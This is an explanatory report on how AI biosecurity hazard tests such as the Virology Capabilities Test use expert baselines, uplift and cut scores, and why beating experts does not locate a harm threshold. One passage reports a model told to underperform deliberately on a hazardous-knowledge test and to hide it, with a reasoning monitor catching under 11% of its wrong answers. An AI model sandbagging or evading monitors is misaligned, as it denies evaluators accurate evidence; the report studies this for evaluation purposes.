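# Why separating novices, experts and models does not locate harm thresholds in AI hazard tests

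## Expert comparisons, uplift and thresholds explained

An AI hazard test is a set of questions or tasks that developers and governments use to judge whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. These tests now have legal and commercial consequences. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, that New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly, and that several developers have promised to act when results cross stated risk thresholds.

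In a hypothetical test of 100 written questions about work with dangerous pathogens, novices answer 5% correctly, experts 22% and an AI model 44%. These scores alone do not show how dangerous the model is.

We can safely conclude that the questions are hard, that the experts know something the novices don't, and that the model beats both groups on these questions. The scores don't establish that danger begins at 22%, the experts' score, or that the model is well past that point, because nobody in this test tried to make anything and no novice used the model. The questions may cover the step that stops most would-be attackers, or steps that an attacker could skip, and the three scores could be the same either way.

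*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a virology test on which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

### What a difference between groups can establish

A known-groups comparison checks a test by seeing whether groups already believed to differ in a skill get different scores. The method is old and not specific to AI. *Known groups method*, an entry on the stroke-rehabilitation website Strokengine, gives the example of a depression scale, on which people known to be depressed should score higher than people known not to be.

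Its classic statement is in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955). An employer who uses a test with wooden blocks to predict how applicants will do on the job, for example, can check the scores against how they later perform. Job performance is the criterion, the outside standard for judging the test. Many psychological traits have no fully adequate criterion, so the tester has to argue from indirect evidence that the scores reflect the trait (the "construct"). A hazard test is in a similar position, since the outcome that matters is an attack that everyone hopes never to observe.

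Group differences are one kind of indirect evidence. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale of attitudes toward the church, which Thurstone and Chave checked by comparing church members with people who did not go to church. The two groups scored differently, as expected. If they hadn't, the result would have cast serious doubt on the scale. But attendance was only a rough stand-in for attitude, and the comparison did not show the score at which a lukewarm member stops attending.

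Cronbach and Meehl expected "only coarse correspondence" between scores and groups, with some overlap between the groups, and they distrusted a match that was too good. On an intelligence test for schoolchildren, an item that correlated 0.95 with age would be suspect because it would measure little except age. By the same reasoning, some novices should outscore some experts on the invented pathogen test, and a perfect separation might mean that the questions depend on professional vocabulary.

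They also treated group differences as one method among several. A tester can look at correlations with other tests, how the items correlate with one another, how scores change after some intervention, and how people arrive at their answers. Two of their cases are relevant to AI models. In the first, if coaching raises a pupil's test score but doesn't improve the schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. The same worry applies to a model's score, because developers can train a model on material that resembles a test. The second is a Navy aptitude test. A researcher studied how people performed on it and found that it involved two separate abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. A model might likewise score 44% by working out its answers differently from an expert who scores 22%.

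Strictly, the known-groups comparison in the invented test is between the novices' 5% and the experts' 22%. Observers had grounds to believe beforehand that experts know more than novices, but they didn't know where the model stood, which is why they tested it. A test maker could also show that the test separates machines by running a weak model and a strong one. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people, so reading the model's 44% on the human scale requires the further assumption that a given score means the same thing in a machine as in a person.

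Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what scores mean and of the actions people base on that meaning, not of the test itself. Scores depend on the questions, the people answering and the setting, and whether their meaning carries over to another population or setting has to be investigated each time. Messick counted contrasts between novices and experts among the more illuminating sources of evidence about what a score means. He added that evidence about meaning may not be enough to justify using the scores for a practical purpose, which requires specific evidence that the test is relevant to that purpose and useful in that setting.

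So the same scores can support one claim but not another. The gap between 5% and 22% is decent evidence that people who score high on this test know more about handling pathogens, which is an interpretation of the scores. It is hardly evidence that a developer should restrict any model that scores above 22%, which is a use of them. *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing (2014 Edition)* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) issues jointly with two other professional bodies, gives the everyday example of a school district that tests children for kindergarten readiness and turns away the low scorers. If high scorers go on to do better at kindergarten tasks, the test predicts what the district hoped it would. To claim that its policy is best for the children, the district also needs evidence that children below the chosen score gain more from staying out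 than from going in.

### Four scores and two kinds of line

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose that a separate group of novices takes the invented test with access to the model and scores 20%.

| Who answers the questions | Score | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with ordinary internet access | 5% | Control group's score |
| Novices who also use the model | 20% | Assisted score |
| Experts without the model | 22% | Expert baseline |
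| The model by itself | 44% | Standalone score |

The control group does the same task without the model, and its score represents what people could do anyway. Because search engines now write AI answers, researchers have to decide how strictly to keep AI out of the control group. Zhang and colleagues had control participants turn off Google's AI summaries and use ordinary web results.

The expert baseline also depends on test conditions. In the same study, experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. If the experts in the invented test had a full day and could consult a colleague, they might reach 35%. The model's lead would then shrink from 22 points to 9, even though the model had not changed.

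Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than comparable people do without it. Here, novices scored 20% with the model and 5% without it, so their uplift is a ratio of four or a difference of 15 points. Ratios and differences can give quite different impressions, since a rise from 1% to 4% is also fourfold but is only three points. The 39-point gap between the model and the unaided novices is not uplift, because it doesn't compare people with the model to people without it. Experts can have uplift as well. If they scored 33% with the model's help, their uplift would be a ratio of 1.5, or 11 points. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 practitioners about such studies, remark that "uplift" is a misnomer, since some of the studies find no gain.

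The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines a cut score as a point on a scale at or above which people report, interpret or act on scores differently from those below it. A developer that decides to restrict every model scoring 22% or more has set a cut score of 22%, without needing to discover anything about that score.

Zieky and Perie say in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that there are no "true" cut scores for a perfect panel of judges to find. Raising a cut score reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and which error is worse depends on the case. In licensing airline pilots, for example, passing someone who deserves to fail clearly does more harm than failing someone who deserves to pass. On a hazard test, a low cut score will flag harmless models, while a high one will let dangerous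 models through. Zieky and Perie also observe that one test may need several cut scores. A university might require more fluent English from graduate students of English than from graduate students of mathematics. Similarly, a developer could use a score of 22% to trigger a more expensive study and a much higher score to stop a release.

A harm threshold is the test score above which a model adds more risk than someone with the authority to decide has judged tolerable. A developer can't set one just by announcing it, because it depends partly on how the world works. The invented model is far past the threshold if models start to exceed the tolerated risk at a score of 15%, but well short of it if they start at 70%. The scores of 5%, 22% and 44% are consistent with both possibilities. They are also consistent with the test covering skills whose absence never held attackers back, in which case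 no score on it marks a harm threshold.

Tolerance, the amount of added risk a decision-maker will accept, is the part of the threshold that does not come from facts about the world. Suppose two agencies agree on every estimate, including that releasing the model would raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack from 10 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. One accepts this increase for the sake of the model's benefits to medicine, and the other refuses. The second agency will set the harm threshold at a lower score, and further testing of the model will not resolve their disagreement.

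### From a good answer to a harm

Several things have to happen before the model's 44% score could lead to anyone being hurt. The details depend on the threat model, which is a stated account of who might cause harm, by what route, and what now stops them. That person might be a complete novice or a trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge, but the chain of events is broadly the same.

1. The model answers the questions well.
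2. A user obtains the answers and applies them.
3. The user succeeds at the physical task.
4. That success changes the chance of an attack.

The standalone score applies only to the first link. At the second, a user has to know what to ask, get past any refusals, and tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, which are the majority in the invented test. A user does not always do worse than the model alone, however. Zhang and colleagues point out that testing a model by itself, one answer at a time, could overestimate or underestimate what its users can do, because a user can talk to several models for hours while learning and refining a plan.

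The third link depends on equipment, materials and manual skill, which written questions don't test. The fourth depends on the users and their circumstances. A model adds no risk by helping someone who would have succeeded without it or who doesn't want to harm anyone, but it may add a lot by helping a willing user who lacked only one answer.

A known-groups comparison of novices with experts checks the test rather than directly measuring a link in this chain. It shows that the test responds to a skill that people have in different amounts. Running the model on the same test then gives some evidence about the first link. An uplift study with the same written questions covers part of the second, but only as far as using the answers on paper. These studies provide no data on anything after that, where two models with identical standalone scores could differ widely, for example if one refuses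 most dangerous requests and the other refuses none.

Even if a test ranks novices, experts and models correctly, the harm threshold could lie almost anywhere on its scale, though this claim needs a more formal argument than the one given here. To place the threshold, someone has to connect scores with what users achieve outside the test, then decide how much added risk to accept.

People who accept this still disagree about what to do when a model beats the experts. Some would act on the score alone, because too much caution may do far less harm than too little. Others first want to see how people use the model. Paskov and colleagues lean this way. They argue that benchmarks alone are poor predictors of a model's effects in the world and that uplift studies could help improve the predictions, though much of their paper catalogues what can go wrong with such studies. Some people would accept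 only laboratory results, because the hard part of the work is physical. Others think the main disagreement is over how much risk to tolerate, which makes the threshold more a matter for public decision than for measurement. A regulator could combine these views by restricting a model now on the basis of its score, funding laboratory trials, and lifting the restriction if the trials found no uplift.

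## What the virology test measured and found

The claim that language models outperform expert virologists rests mostly on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in April 2025. Experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. These results are close to the invented scores of 22% and 44% used so far in this report.

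### How the makers built the test

The VCT tests troubleshooting. A typical question presents a laboratory problem, and the person answering has to find its cause or choose a sensible next step. Most questions include a picture. The makers wanted to test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that virologists pick up from colleagues rather than textbooks.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Contributors needed at least one year of graduate-level research in virology and averaged just under six. Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions, and neither contributors nor reviewers knew who the others were. The makers removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

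This last step affects what a known-groups comparison can show, because the gap between novices and experts is partly a product of how the makers chose the questions. If they discard the questions non-experts can answer, non-experts are bound to do badly on the rest, so it is not very surprising that novices with ordinary internet access later scored about 5%. The gap between experts and models is less affected, since the filter didn't obviously favour either.

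The questions cover dual-use methods, which could serve both medicine and weapons, and some closely related methods. The makers left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that they considered too hazardous. The remaining methods are all standard techniques that laboratories use daily for beneficial research, and SecureBio says explicitly that the VCT does not measure hazardousness as such.

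The questions also work in an open-ended form, but Zhang and colleagues report that the expert baseline comes from a multiple-response format, which they used for models as well. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. The scoring rule, which appears as a formula in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), is exact match:

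accuracy = (questions on which the selected statements are exactly the true ones) ÷ (all questions)

There is no partial credit, so someone who judges five statements out of six correctly gets the same zero as someone who gets all six wrong. Someone who flipped a coin for each of the six statements would get about one question in 64 right.

### The expert baseline and the 2025 results

About three dozen virologists supplied the expert baseline, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. None of them took the whole test; each received only questions in the areas they said they knew best. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott add, in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), that the experts had not helped write or review the questions they received.

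An average of 22.1% looks low for specialists working in their own areas with internet access. Part of the explanation is that each correct answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse at finding that consensus than it had expected. It thinks the models do well because their training text contains the views of many specialists, which would mean the test compares each expert with something closer to a group.

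So the 22.1% measures how often one virologist agrees completely with a small group of peers, not how often that virologist could fix a failed experiment. The answer key may also contain mistakes. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with it, and asks how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

Among the other models in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, all but one of the frontier models outperformed the experts. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it dates to February 2024, more than a year before the test was published.

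The two headline figures are based on different sets of questions, because the models answered the whole test and each expert answered only part of it. The finding that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists is a better comparison, because o3 and each virologist were compared on the same questions.

Suppose a virologist answers 20 questions in her speciality and gets five right. The researchers compare her score with o3's on the same 20 questions, and if o3 got more than five right, it outperformed her. They repeat this for each expert, and o3's percentile is the share of experts it outperformed.

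With about 36 experts, 94% is roughly 34 people. One expert more or less would move the figure by nearly three points, so we shouldn't read much into AI Frontiers putting o3 in the 95th percentile. The percentile also doesn't show how far o3 outscored the experts. It would be the same whether o3 beat every expert by one question or by ten. It compares o3 with the people who took the test, not with virologists in general, and it isn't the chance that any given answer is right. Under exact-match scoring, o3 got more than half the questions wrong.

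In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times each on eight biology benchmarks, including the text-only portion of the VCT. The top score on the VCT portion rose more than fourfold over that period. Models also reached or passed expert level on several of the other benchmarks. Telling a model to reason step by step made little difference, although models with built-in extended reasoning typically did better. Scores on some of the older benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, which suggested to Justen that those benchmarks were saturated and that some of their data contained errors.

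### Why twice the score is not twice the skill

Justen describes o3 as performing twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions. This is true of the scores, but exact-match scoring magnifies differences, which makes "twice" hard to interpret.

Suppose that every question has six statements, that a test-taker judges each statement correctly with the same probability, and that errors are independent. The chance of getting the whole question right is then the per-statement accuracy raised to the sixth power. Invented accuracies of 78% and 87% would give scores of about 22% (0.78⁶) and 43% (0.87⁶), close to those of the experts and o3. In this example, o3 makes 13 errors per hundred statements and an expert makes 22, which is a real improvement but not double the skill, even though o3's score is about twice as high.

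The ratio also depends on how many statements the question writer happened to include:

| Statements per question | Score at 78% per statement | Score at 87% per statement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 57% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 22% | 43% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 8% | 25% | 3.0 |

The same two people could therefore differ by a factor of 1.5 or 3 with no change in what either knows about virology.

This illustration assumes that errors on different statements are independent, but the statements in a question all concern one experiment, so a person who misunderstands it will probably get several wrong together. At the opposite extreme, if people either understood a scenario completely or flipped coins, a score of 22% would mean understanding about 21% of the scenarios, and a score of 44% about 43%. In that case, o3 really would understand twice as many. The truth is presumably somewhere in between,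 and we can't determine where from exact-match scores.

Partial-credit scores would help show how close wrong answers came to being correct. Zhang and colleagues also calculated an edit distance, which counts the statements a person would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. The doubling exaggerates the gap between experts and the model if experts usually miss by one statement, but not if they usually miss by four.

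The strict rule has some merit, because an experiment may still fail when a virologist is right about five things and wrong about the sixth. This is a reason to think that small differences in knowledge sometimes matter a lot in practice, but we would need evidence from laboratories to learn how often.

The 94% figure is less sensitive to all this. If every question had the same number of statements and the simple model above held, a different number would alter the expected scores and the gaps between them, but not their order.

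### Scores since 2025

The 2025 figures are out of date but still cited. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models that reason before answering, gives o3's 43.8% as the key VCT result. By May 2026, Hindustan Times was reporting scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models, on a par with teams of the top human virologists. Teams are a sensible comparison because the answer key records a consensus, whereas the 22% baseline comes from virologists working individually. In the six-statement illustration, a score of 61% corresponds to about 92% accuracy per statement.

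Other recent scores come from different sets of questions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a fairly small coding model with three other open models on the original 101 text-only questions. Reflection AI tested its Beam model, which anyone can download, and twelve other open models on the 107 text-only questions in a new version of the VCT. That version, from July 2026, has 279 questions in total.

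| Question set | Expert reference | Model scores | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, 322 questions | 22.1% | o3, 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Original test (article describes 322 questions) | 22% | Latest models of May 2026, 55–61% | Hindustan Times |
| Original test, 101 text-only questions | 22% | From 23.8% (Code World Model) to 40.7% (gpt-oss-120b) | Meta |
| New version, 107 text-only questions | 21.1% | Beam, 52%; GLM-5.2, the leader, 56.4% | Reflection AI |

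Both the questions and the models changed between the last two rows, so the 16-point difference does not measure how much open models improved. Beam scored 52%, about two and a half times the expert reference on its own question set. Beam didn't have to interpret any images, so this score can't be used to measure how far it trails the models at 55% to 61%.

Small differences within a row call for caution too. Meta's 95% confidence intervals on the text-only questions extend 6 to 8 points either side of each score. The 4.4-point gap between Beam and GLM-5.2 comes from a similar number of questions, so it may be weak evidence of which model knows more virology.

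The expert baseline needs to be interpreted as carefully as the model scores. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes results on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, also from SecureBio and with images, for which the average human baseline is 40%. That is nearly double the VCT's 22% expert baseline for what sounds like the same skill. Easier questions or a more forgiving format could alone explain the gap. A developer who compared a model's score on the 350 questions with the VCT baseline would greatly overstate the model's lead.

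### A baseline that every model exceeds

The VCT's companion, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), covers practical laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons, so it is more directly relevant to the danger than the VCT is. Reflection AI used the HPCT's 100 text-only questions, under the same exact-match rule. The expert reference score is 31%, which SecureBio describes as above the median score of biologists who answered questions in their own areas.

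All 13 models in the Beam report exceeded the 31% expert baseline. They scored from 48.3% to 61%, with Beam at the top and the leading five within a single point of each other. A pass mark of 31% therefore does not distinguish between these models. The same holds for SecureBio's molecular biology test, where the lowest-scoring of the 13 models got 43.2% against an expert reference of 33%.

The expert baseline can still sort weaker models. On the HPCT, Meta measured its own Code World Model at 31.2% and Llama 4 Maverick at 39.4%, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder at 33.2%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 48.1%, with margins of 8 or 9 points. Only gpt-oss-120b is clearly above the experts' 31%. Meta reports the expert figure with a margin of zero, but it is an estimate from a sample of people, and including its uncertainty would make the comparison even less clear.

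A developer could also use the baseline to check whether an intervention worked, for example by removing hazardous material from a model's training data and seeing whether the score falls from 60% to below 31%. But Reflection AI counts any refusal on the HPCT as a wrong answer, so a low score could mean that the model doesn't know the answers or that it knows them and declines to give them. A determined user might get around those refusals. On another SecureBio test, World-Class Biology, Reflection AI counted refusals separately. Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and leaving those responses out raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth.

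The scale has room above the expert baseline. SecureBio reports on its dashboard of biology tests that frontier models have passed the human-expert baselines and that capabilities continue to rise. It intends the dashboard to show when a test saturates. Until that happens, the difference between scores of 48% and 61% on the HPCT is still informative, even though both are usually described as "superhuman".

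But a model's rank depends on the test. Beam came first of 13 on the HPCT, tied for third on the text-only VCT and came eighth on the molecular biology test. It came eleventh on each of two further tasks, in which the models used software tools to work on DNA designs instead of answering questions.

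## The case for acting when a model scores at expert level

Models kept improving after they outscored the average virologist. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it scored 52.0% on the VCT and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test. Of the models SecureBio had tested before, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done the same. Some people who study biological risk think a result like this is reason enough to put safeguards on a model, even if nobody has yet observed it helping a novice in a laboratory.

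### The expert-adviser argument

People who favor acting at expert level argue that few people can work out why a virology experiment failed, and very few of those would help a stranger who wanted to hurt people. A model with the same skill is available to anyone with an account. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post presenting the VCT, calls expert-level troubleshooting "inherently dual-use". The summary of Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025) warns that rapid progress could "democratize dangerous biological expertise".

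The virologist Marc Eloit, whom Wain-Hobson quotes in *Anthropic Park 2*, holds a more guarded version of this argument. Eloit was commenting on cases of biological misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026. He had seen none that required AI, but he thought AI put the protocols "within reach of a wider audience" and so increased the risk.

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

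1. Few people have the expertise to make a dangerous pathogen, and hardly any of them would help an attacker.
2. Expert advice is the main thing most novices lack.
3. The model's advice is as good as an expert's.
4. Novices can get that advice from the model.
5. A novice with an expert adviser would succeed often enough to matter. *(A test score cannot establish this.)*

If all five are true, releasing the model gives many more people the means to cause mass harm. The VCT score is evidence that the model's advice is as good as an expert's, at least on written questions. We can estimate how many virologists there are, and testers can check whether a model's safeguards stop people from getting its advice. The claim that novices mainly lack advice is more of a conjecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, hypothesizes that laboratory skills,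 especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, are among the main bottlenecks.

To find out whether advised novices succeed, someone has to give novices an adviser and watch them work. Even if a model scores 100%, its users may be unable to carry out what it tells them. PhD students have expert advisers nearby, and their experiments can still fail for months. But PhD students are usually attempting something new, while an attacker could try to repeat work that others have already done.

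The argument doesn't depend on most novices succeeding. Good advice could matter if it let two people in a thousand succeed where none would have before. Those people needn't be complete novices. Jasper Götting, in SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, guesses that the first offenders will be people who were almost capable already and got a little extra help.

SecureBio's own testing gives this version some support. In about 22 hours of conversation with GPT-5.5, its experts found that the model tended to steer risky questions towards general concepts. They thought this probably made it less helpful to novices, but that it might still help experienced actors. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a model that OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, describes "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", although the experts still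 had to make up for the model's poor judgement. Both findings are users' impressions, without a control group. A half-trained biologist would more plausibly succeed with an expert adviser than a beginner would. But there are fewer half-trained biologists than beginners, and a larger share of them could have found the answer elsewhere.

### Why a low score is more informative than a high one

If an attacker needs help with troubleshooting and a properly tested model is bad at it, we can rule the model out as a source of that help. Even if the model is good at troubleshooting, we don't know whether the attacker would succeed, because the attacker needs other things too.

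Some invented numbers show how lopsided this can be. Say that before any test we put the chance that a model would give novices serious help at 10%. A model that would give such help is almost certain to score at expert level, with a probability of 98%. A model that wouldn't has a 60% chance of reaching expert level anyway, since it could know plenty of virology and be no use to a beginner. The chance that the model is dangerous then becomes:

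after a high score: (0.10 × 0.98) ÷ (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15%

after a low score: (0.10 × 0.02) ÷ (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 0.6%

The low score all but settles the matter, while the high score moves us only from 10% to 15%.

A low score is good evidence that a model is not dangerous only if the harm requires the tested skill and testers draw out everything the model can do. A dangerous model may score low because it refuses questions, lacks tools that a real user would have, or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). If 30% of dangerous models failed the test for reasons like these, a low score would reduce the chance that a model is dangerous only to about 8%, which is too high to rule much out.

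OpenAI has evidence that this problem is growing. When it instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, an automated monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. The monitor caught nearly all such answers from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't suggest that its published scores are too low. But it means that a low score from a very capable model deserves less trust than it used to.

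### The dispute over o1-preview

The first well-known dispute over ruling out high risk from a model came in 2024. When OpenAI released o1-preview that September, it raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from low to medium because the model helped experts with planning. OpenAI did not raise the rating to high, reasoning that a novice would need hands-on laboratory skills that the model couldn't replace.

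Luca Righetti, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that OpenAI's tests didn't support this claim. The tests would have supported it if they had been clearly easier than coaching a novice through laboratory work and o1-preview had clearly failed them. On ProtocolQA, which asks for the mistake in a laboratory protocol, the final model scored 81% and human experts about 79%. On a test of tacit knowledge, a near-final version scored 69%, and OpenAI gave no expert score.

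The only clear gap was on a third test, about planning DNA work, where the model scored 39% and experts scored 60%. But the experts had used specialist software that the model didn't have. And the test was designed to find out whether models could assist professional biologists, so a model might fail it and still be a great help to a beginner.

Righetti concluded only that the published results left open whether o1-preview was dangerous. In an earlier post, Righetti had argued that a high score on a knowledge test was not enough to justify very costly measures, such as pausing development, and that developers should agree in advance on a realistic trial that would be enough. These positions are consistent because an expert-level score is poor evidence of either safety or danger.

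OpenAI has since stopped claiming that its leading models can't help novices. In its July 2025 *ChatGPT agent* system card, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still applied the safeguards for its High capability level. It did the same for GPT-5 and gave the same explanation in the *GPT-5* card.

### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

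A developer that restricts a harmless model loses revenue and hinders legitimate researchers, but it can lift the restriction later. If it fails to restrict a dangerous model, people may die. Götting calls this a "catastrophic asymmetry" and thinks a mistaken all-clear would do far more harm than a false alarm.

Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, M the cost of missing a danger and F the cost of a false alarm. A restriction that works perfectly is worth imposing when

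p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever p is above about 5%. In the example above, p is above that level for the high-scoring model (15%) and well below it for the low-scoring model (0.6%).

But the untested model, at 10%, was above the threshold too. The case for restricting it existed before the high score, though a low score would have removed that case. I think this is the most defensible version of the position, because it doesn't depend on an expert-level score proving that anyone is in danger. The developer should act because it lacks the evidence that would have justified not acting.

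The result depends heavily on numbers that no test provides. If a missed danger is only four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting rises to 20%, and the high-scoring model falls below it. Someone who initially put the chance of danger at 1% instead of 10% would put it at 1.6% after the high score, and would need to consider a missed danger about 60 times as bad as a false alarm to justify acting. The type of restriction also matters. A filter that blocks a few risky questions does little harm, so a small chance of danger can justify it, but withholding a model from everyone needs a much stronger reason.

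Anthropic reasoned this way when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", but did not claim that Opus 4 could provide this help.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined this decision for the research organisation Epoch AI, along with the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. They concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Models had already reached the top of most public benchmarks, and companies published too little about their other tests for outsiders to interpret them. Hardly any of the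 tests covered hands-on skill or access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg found the VCT more informative than the other common benchmarks and thought beating experts on it made the worry more credible, but they remained sceptical of inferring uplift from such questions.

They nevertheless judged that Anthropic was "largely justified" in taking precautions. The sceptics' objections weren't decisive either, since many people already have access to laboratories, and virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles. The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different questions. A model with a 15% chance of being dangerous may be worth restricting, even though it is probably harmless and the evidence hasn't shown it to be dangerous.

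### Götting's ranking of the evidence

A critic could accept all this and still ask developers to wait for laboratory trials, which would replace guesses about p with data. Götting replies by ranking the available evidence, from weakest to strongest:

1. Theoretical arguments, which are cheap and got the field started, but don't persuade sceptics.
2. Evaluations of models, including tests like the VCT.
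3. Laboratory uplift studies.
4. Actual attacks or near misses, which everyone hopes to avoid.

Götting estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. A laboratory study with enough participants costs millions. Researchers might repeat one every year, but not for every model release. Götting considers only one study so far large enough, the one by the organisation Active Site. A badly designed study can also miss a real effect, and readers may then conclude that there is no risk. Even an attack might not settle the argument, because investigators would have to show that the attacker couldn't have done it without AI.

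Götting compares evaluations to test-tube studies of a new drug, which come between theory and clinical trials. He concedes that evaluations have serious weaknesses, and writes that "the linkage between eval performance and harm potential is poorly understood". Scores also tend to rise smoothly while usefulness can jump, as it did when coding agents became good enough for everyday work. It may be impossible to predict where such a jump would come in biology. He hopes that researchers will eventually tie scores to the results of laboratory studies.

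Götting works for the organisation that makes the VCT, so we might expect him to defend tests like it. His point about cost is still a good reason to run evaluations and act on them provisionally, but it doesn't make them better measures of danger.

### How developers use expert baselines

OpenAI's High level covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI judged whether GPT-6 Astra had reached this level using red-teaming (having people attack the model to find weaknesses), outside testing, earlier laboratory studies and four written tests. For each written test, it used an expert score as an "indicative threshold". This was the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile on three of the tests, and the score that the experts' most common answer to each question would earn on the tacit-knowledge test.

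| Test | Expert score used | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (the VCT's 322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four expert baselines, and OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. It added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion and that two of the tests may be too easy to be worth keeping. OpenAI inferred from the comparison with experts that it should apply safeguards, but did not infer that novices using Astra would succeed.

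The count of three depends on how OpenAI scores refusals. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, ten fewer than the 48 needed to match the experts' 80%. It passed only because OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI does this to get an upper limit on what the model might know.

A later release suggests that limit is generous. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to organisations it approves, has the same weights as Astra but refuses less. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it refused 9.4% of the questions on this test, compared with Astra's 29.2%, and got 78.3% right. That is 47 out of 60, one short of the threshold. With refusals counted as correct, it scored 85%, compared with Astra's 90%, which suggests that Astra would have got some of its refused questions wrong. OpenAI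 again found that the model exceeded three of the four thresholds, kept the High classification, and cautioned that the tests did not fully examine a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

Models that exceed three of four baselines have not always received the same classification. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exceeded the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. Yet METR described o3 as only close to the High threshold. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating o3 and Astra differently, since the sets of tests were different and o3 fell short on the newer TroubleshootingBench, which Astra passed.

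METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would need to exceed. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process", and later said it had internal thresholds but didn't share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication, though METR says OpenAI's review didn't change the conclusions. The Astra card is more open because it gives a number for each test, but readers still can't work out the classification from the numbers alone.

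Some expert baselines are no longer very informative about a new model. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, outscored every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe an effort to move from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes two other kinds of test that OpenAI is trying. In one, the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments. The other measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself.

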